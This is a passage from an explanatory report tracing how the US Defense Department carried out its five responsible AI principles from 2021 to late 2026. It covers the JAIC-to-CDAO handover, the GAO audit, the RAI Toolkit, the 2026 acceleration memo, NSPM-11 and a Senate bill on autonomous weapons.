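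In line 1.4.2, the DoD makes a firmer commitment, to address AI ethics in its update of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The directive already required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Adding the principles to the directive would put them in a policy that weapons programmes had to follow, whereas a toolkit or a course is easier to ignore. The directive would still not cover software that only recommends a target to a person.

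### What outside experts thought

In September and October 2021, FedScoop reported that the DoD had still not finished its guidance. Paul Scharre of CNAS replied that implementation involves more than one document. The DIU's work supports his point, since it published its own guidelines that November without waiting for the Pathway. But the services still had to wait for the Pathway to learn what the whole department expected of them.

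In a March 2022 commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, Megan Lamberth of CNAS wrote that the DoD's repeated statements on responsible AI suggested its interest was not waning. But she thought the JAIC still had to turn the principles into practices that the department's many components could understand and repeat. She expected slow purchasing and shortages of talent and usable data to persist. When the Pathway appeared three months later, she told DefenseScoop that it made clearer which offices had the most at stake, and that she wanted to see how it would affect what the services built and bought.

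Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution doubted that the department had the infrastructure for the plan. She told DefenseScoop that shared repositories and workspaces need cloud computing, and that they don't work if offices keep their data separate or security rules restrict access to open applications. Such barriers would affect the proposed central repository of exemplary AI uses. For example, if the Navy cannot open the Air Force's test records, it may repeat a mistake that the Air Force has already documented. The Pathway called for RAI leads to report infrastructure barriers, but fixing them would still require funding.

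Spirk otherwise admired the plan, but he worried about staffing. The DoD needed people who understood both the technology and the military work it supported, and he expected significant gaps. His warning carries some weight because he had recently run the department's data office. It also applies to the decentralised design he praised, because each component needs its own experts to judge its own systems.

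Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the Pathway "the right next step" and thought that even its modest-looking tasks were ambitious. He had been the JAIC's director of strategy and policy, so he was partly judging work he had helped to start. He said the DoD generally lacked mature procedures for proving that AI met the standards for safety-critical uses, and he feared that a shortage of testers would later delay promising systems.

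On line 1.4.1, Allen opposed a separate ethics review. He wanted the DoD to build responsible AI "into — not on top of" its existing processes, such as safety standards and legal reviews of weapons. Programmes already have to pass those checks, so the principles would gain some of the checks' authority. But reviewers might keep asking only their usual questions. A lawyer, for example, may find a weapon lawful without examining whether its training data match the place where troops will use it. Allen's approach therefore works only if the DoD adds new criteria to the existing reviews and assigns people who can apply them.

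DefenseScoop reported that the council named trust as the goal of responsible AI and used the word dozens of times without clearly defining it. Pinelis said her field tried to avoid the word, because it has hundreds of definitions, and preferred "justified confidence", which rests on tests and measurements. When she did speak of warfighters' trust, she measured it by whether they used the equipment. Use is easy to observe, but it does not alone show that soldiers' confidence is justified, because they can also rely on a bad system.

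*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, published later in 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued more broadly that the five principles were not sufficient without standard definitions. The DoD would need these definitions for the Pathway's own tasks on contracts, risk management and international norms. The paper proposed borrowing most of them from a draft framework by NIST. The DoD would keep "responsible" and "traceable", which CSET considered specific to the military, and bring "equitable", "reliable" and "governable" closer to NIST's terms. It would also add six terms, including accuracy, robustness and privacy.

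The principles are split up because some combine properties that an engineer has to test separately. "Governable", for instance, covers both whether a system performs its intended function and whether people can shut it down, and a model could pass one test and fail the other. CSET also wanted to restore robustness, which the DoD had dropped from the Board's wording, because an enemy will deliberately look for a system's weaknesses.

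Even with common definitions, somebody would still have to decide how much accuracy or robustness is enough for each use. As CSET noted, a 1 per cent error rate means something different in a lethal system than in one that recommends supplies. But CSET had identified a basic gap in the Pathway. The JAIC had set out in 2020 to give the department a shared vocabulary. Two years later, the DoD had a plan with 64 tasks, but the people who had to carry them out still lacked common definitions.

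## The handover to the CDAO in 2022 and what became of the work

The CDAO, which was responsible for seeing those 64 tasks through, was new. Hicks ordered its creation on December 8, 2021, and announced on February 1, 2022, that it had begun operating. It was to be fully running by June, the month she signed the Pathway. A senior JAIC official told the GAO in March 2022 that the DoD intended to formally close the JAIC by September 30, the end of the fiscal year.

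The *Organization* page on the CDAO's website lists the four bodies that merged: the JAIC; the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists; the office of the Chief Data Officer; and Advana, a data analytics platform that had belonged to the department's comptroller. Hicks wanted a single senior official to integrate data, AI and digital services, which made practical sense because the people who built AI models had often depended on other offices for data.

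The merger into the CDAO mainly preserved the JAIC's existing access to the deputy secretary. According to the GAO, the fiscal 2021 defence act had already moved the JAIC's director up to report to the deputy secretary, but that provision lasted only two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), however, describes the merger as a promotion from reporting to the chief information officer to reporting directly to the deputy secretary.

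The CDAO inherited the JAIC's coordinating role, the RAI Working Council and almost all of the unfinished work. The functions Hicks set out for it in February 2022 were broader than the JAIC's. They included leading AI policy, removing barriers to adoption and building shared infrastructure, but did not include stopping another component's project.

### The GAO's review of the JAIC's last months

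The GAO published a review of the DoD's AI work on March 30, 2022. Its auditors compared nine AI strategies and plans with the features of a comprehensive strategy. They also sent a survey to 61 people in 39 organisations about how they worked together, and 54 replied.

Six of the nine documents fully covered ethical values, but none fully covered risk, and five omitted it. None fully described the resources required. The DoD could therefore commit itself to ethical AI without working out what might go wrong or how to pay for the tests. The GAO made seven recommendations. The DoD accepted them all, and the GAO has since closed six.

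| Recommendation | Status | What the DoD did |
|---|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Closed | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 |
| Review the strategy periodically | Closed | Set up an annual review process in March 2024 |
| Draw up a roadmap for the AI inventory | Closed | Gave one to the White House budget office |
| Define outcomes and measure performance | Closed | Set goals in 2023 and a process for developing indicators in 2024 |
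| Draw up a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation | Closed | Moved key parts into Advana, then discontinued the platform |
| Establish common terminology | Closed | Issued a lexicon in September 2023 |
| Define roles and responsibilities | Open | Issued a CDAO charter in November 2024, but had not published the directive on roles by August 2025 |

A closed recommendation shows that the DoD took a step that satisfied the auditors, but the DoD may not have changed how it builds AI. The clearest case is the Joint Common Foundation, the platform into which the JAIC had planned to build its ethics checkpoints. In September 2025 the CDAO told the GAO that it had dropped the platform in favour of alternatives that various programmes had adopted. There is no public sign that these alternatives include the checkpoints.

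The lexicon partly addresses CSET's complaint about missing definitions, since officials said they would take their AI terms from a NIST glossary. The recommendation that is still open matters most for the principles, because it concerns the JAIC's old problem of who can require what from whom. The directive on roles was already late when the DoD reorganised the CDAO in August 2025 and ordered a rewrite of its charter.

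### What happened to five of the Pathway's tasks

| Line of effort | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3.1 | Annual Champions training across the DoD | No public evidence |
| 3.1.1 | Acquisition toolkit with standard contract language | No public evidence of completion |
| 1.1.6 | Channel for reporting concerns about AI | No public evidence |
| 1.4.1 | Explore whether combat systems need a review against the principles | Partly done |
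| 1.4.2 | Address AI ethics in Directive 3000.09 | Done, January 2023 |

The DoD kept its promise on the weapons directive within about seven months. The version of January 25, 2023, requires that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway. For autonomous weapons that need special approval, senior officials must check for this before development starts and again before the weapon enters service. The directive also told the CDAO to write concrete, testable requirements for the principles, a task Pinelis's team had found difficult.

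This is the strongest outcome of the five, because it put the principles into a policy that weapons programmes must follow. It also partly settles line 1.4.1 in the way Allen had wanted, by adding the principles to an existing review. But the directive exempts several types of weapon from the senior review, including some human-supervised defensive systems, and it does not apply to AI outside weapons. The DoD has not made public whether it finished its wider inquiry into combat systems.

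There is no evidence of the other three, but a reporting channel could exist on an internal network without outsiders knowing. Annual training across a department with three million staff would be harder to miss, so it probably did not happen on the scale the Pathway described. The contract language was very likely unfinished, since the CDAO's draft aid for buyers was still under review in May 2025.

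### How a project team uses the RAI Toolkit

The CDAO released its main product for individual projects, the Responsible AI Toolkit, on November 14, 2023. *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), the official notice, describes it as a "voluntary process" for bringing projects into line with the principles. The toolkit builds on the DIU's worksheets, NIST's risk management framework and an engineering standard for ethical concerns in system design.

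A team starts by tagging its project with labels, so that it sees only the relevant questions. It then works through six steps, known as SHIELD, which the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists. For a model that recognises vehicles, they might go as follows:

1. *Set Foundations.* The team identifies the principles and rules that apply and writes "statements of concern", short factual descriptions of risks. One might be that the model could mistake farm trucks for military vehicles.
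2. *Hone Operationalizations.* It turns each concern into something measurable, such as a maximum error rate on farm trucks.
3. *Improve & Innovate.* It tries to reduce the risk, perhaps by adding pictures of farm traffic to the training data.
4. *Evaluate Status.* It tests the model again to see whether the error rate is now acceptable.
5. *Log for Traceability.* It records the results, the decisions and the reasons for them.
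6. *Detect via continuous Monitoring.* Once the model is in service, it watches for a rise in errors, for example after a change of season.

A separate risk guide, DAGR, helps teams find concerns they might otherwise miss. The toolkit also assigns each question to the people best placed to answer it, so a programme manager doesn't need to understand both the training data and the law of war. The toolkit links to more than 70 tools, mostly open-source software from industry, which teams must still put through the normal approval process.

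The toolkit gave projects much of the practical help missing from the Pathway, but it had large gaps. The CDAO called the first version a "minimum viable product" and planned to add templates for model cards and harms analysis, as well as the contract language from line 3.1.1. The first version had no model card template even though the JAIC had tried out a model card on Project Salus in 2020.

The toolkit's bigger weakness is that teams can choose whether to use it. The CDAO's undated *Responsible AI* page claims that the DoD does not develop or deploy AI inconsistent with the principles. A voluntary toolkit cannot guarantee that, and the CDAO has not published figures on how many projects completed the six steps or changed as a result. Another undated CDAO page, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, was still online in some form in July 2026. It is a self-assessment of whether organisations use the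 toolkit effectively, so it provides no independent check.

### A lower place in the hierarchy

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He said this would unify AI strategy and development, speed up delivery and clarify who was responsible for the department's main AI platforms. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said the message to the force was "This isn't a priority."

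A defence official told MeriTalk that the CDAO would keep its statutory duties and that the move would add no layers of review. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, went further in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the new arrangement helped the office move faster. Mapes was defending the structure he worked in, but his claim is plausible for delivering technology. Getting the services to follow common rules is a different task. The JAIC had needed an order from the deputy secretary to bring them into the RAI Working Council, and the CDAO now had another official between it and the deputy secretary.

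In January 2026 the department reorganised its technology offices again. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the reasoning behind the change but expected friction, because the roles of the CDAO, the DIU and other offices had blurred.

### The January 2026 strategy

In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He set up seven priority projects, ranging from drone swarms to chatbots for office staff, and told the CDAO to have new commercial models reach users within 30 days of their public release.

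Hegseth expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade and regards military AI as a race in which speed wins. On this view, caution can also get troops killed, since those with outdated tools may face an enemy with better ones. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning roughly that the department should accept some AI that does not behave quite as intended.

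Delay has real drawbacks, which the five principles barely cover. But the memo gives no evidence for the comparison and applies it to every kind of AI, whereas the Defense Innovation Board had wanted more effort spent on checks where the stakes were higher.

One section of the memo redefines "Responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Until then, the DoD had used the term for carrying out the five principles. Hegseth used it to demand that AI models be free of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and free of suppliers' usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO until April 9 (90 days) to set benchmarks for objectivity, and the under secretary for acquisition until July 8 (180 days) to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

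A reasonable argument for the contract terms is that a supplier that can forbid lawful uses has some control over military operations without being accountable to voters. However, the law is only a minimum standard, and the principles were meant to add to it by requiring, for instance, records of a model's data sources and testing throughout its life. Hegseth called only for terms that let the DoD use a model for any lawful purpose, but the same contracts could also require vendors to supply those records.

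Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised the memo for omitting ethical use and called the AI principles "conspicuously absent". The memo does leave them out, but it does not expressly rescind them. The article also counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to eliminate. Hegseth's list consists of data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and other policies that slow experimentation and fielding. The last category could include ethics rules, but he did not name them.

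The mention of testing matters because the *Reliable* principle depends on it. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. The principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board could probably waive requirements based on them, though no public example is known. He also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo but set no deadline. That order would cover the Pathway and the toolkit, but there is no public account of what the CDAO changed.

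Swarm Forge, one of the seven projects, is an example of the new pace. According to the CDAO's history page, it took new drone capabilities from development to use in the field in 90 days. That schedule leaves room for the DIU's worksheets, which took only a few hours at each stage, but testing a system in each of the places where troops might use it is much harder to fit in.

### NSPM-11 and the weapons directive

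On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It replaces a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. It directs the DoD and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, use several suppliers and prevent any company from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval. The department and agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies.

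NSPM-11 doesn't mention the five principles, but some of its requirements are close to them:

- Commanders remain accountable for lawful use, which overlaps with *Responsible*.
- AI must be reliable and controllable. "Controllability" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, much as *Governable* requires.
- AI must also be robust, including outside its intended operating conditions. This restores a word from the Board's 2019 proposal that the DoD had dropped.
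- The ban on embedding "ideological bias" is narrower than *Equitable*, which covers any unintended bias.

The memorandum has no general requirement for auditable data sources and documentation, the core of *Traceable*. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum's commitments will have little effect until the DoD turns them into tests and rules, which was also true of the principles in 2020.

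The memorandum gave the DoD 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. By early December no report of a new directive had appeared. The 2023 version and its references to the principles therefore still seem to be in force, although the DoD may have updated the directive without publishing the change.

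### A Senate bill to put the principles into law

Three days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would write much of the 2023 directive into law. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would have to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway as they stood on January 1, 2025, so the DoD could not weaken the requirement just by rewriting its own policy. The DoD would have to keep both documents public and publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

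The bill also takes up several unfinished tasks. The CDAO would have to write testable requirements for the principles, and staff would get a confidential way to report concerns about AI, as in line 1.1.6. The DoD would have to review the weapons it already uses and immediately stop using any that it could not certify. This would give the principles a power over individual systems that the JAIC never had. But under another section, the DoD would report its justification for keeping non-compliant systems in the field, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate halt.

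The main design and review rules would have wide exceptions, covering cyber tools, unarmed platforms and systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. A program that scans aerial images for vehicles could fall into the last group, even if commanders relied on it when choosing what to strike.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it, June 8, 2026. No later action is known.

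### Whether the principles are still in force

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. On November 13 the DoD changed the name of the CDAO, the office responsible for the principles, to the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The DoD said that existing programmes would continue without interruption.

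Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the new name does not alter existing AI regulations. But the redesigned website names only Mapes and the office's head, Cameron Stanley. Pentagon spokespeople would not describe the office's other senior posts or provide an updated organisation chart, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone still holds the responsible AI job that Staheli had in 2022.

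The five principles are probably still formally in force, because no public order has withdrawn them and the latest published weapons directive still requires compliance with them. NSPM-11 cancelled the guidance associated with NSM-25, but the principles predate NSM-25 by more than four years. The main doubt comes from Hegseth's order to revise all existing AI guidance. The CDAO may have changed or dropped the principles internally, and the DoD has not said publicly whether it did.
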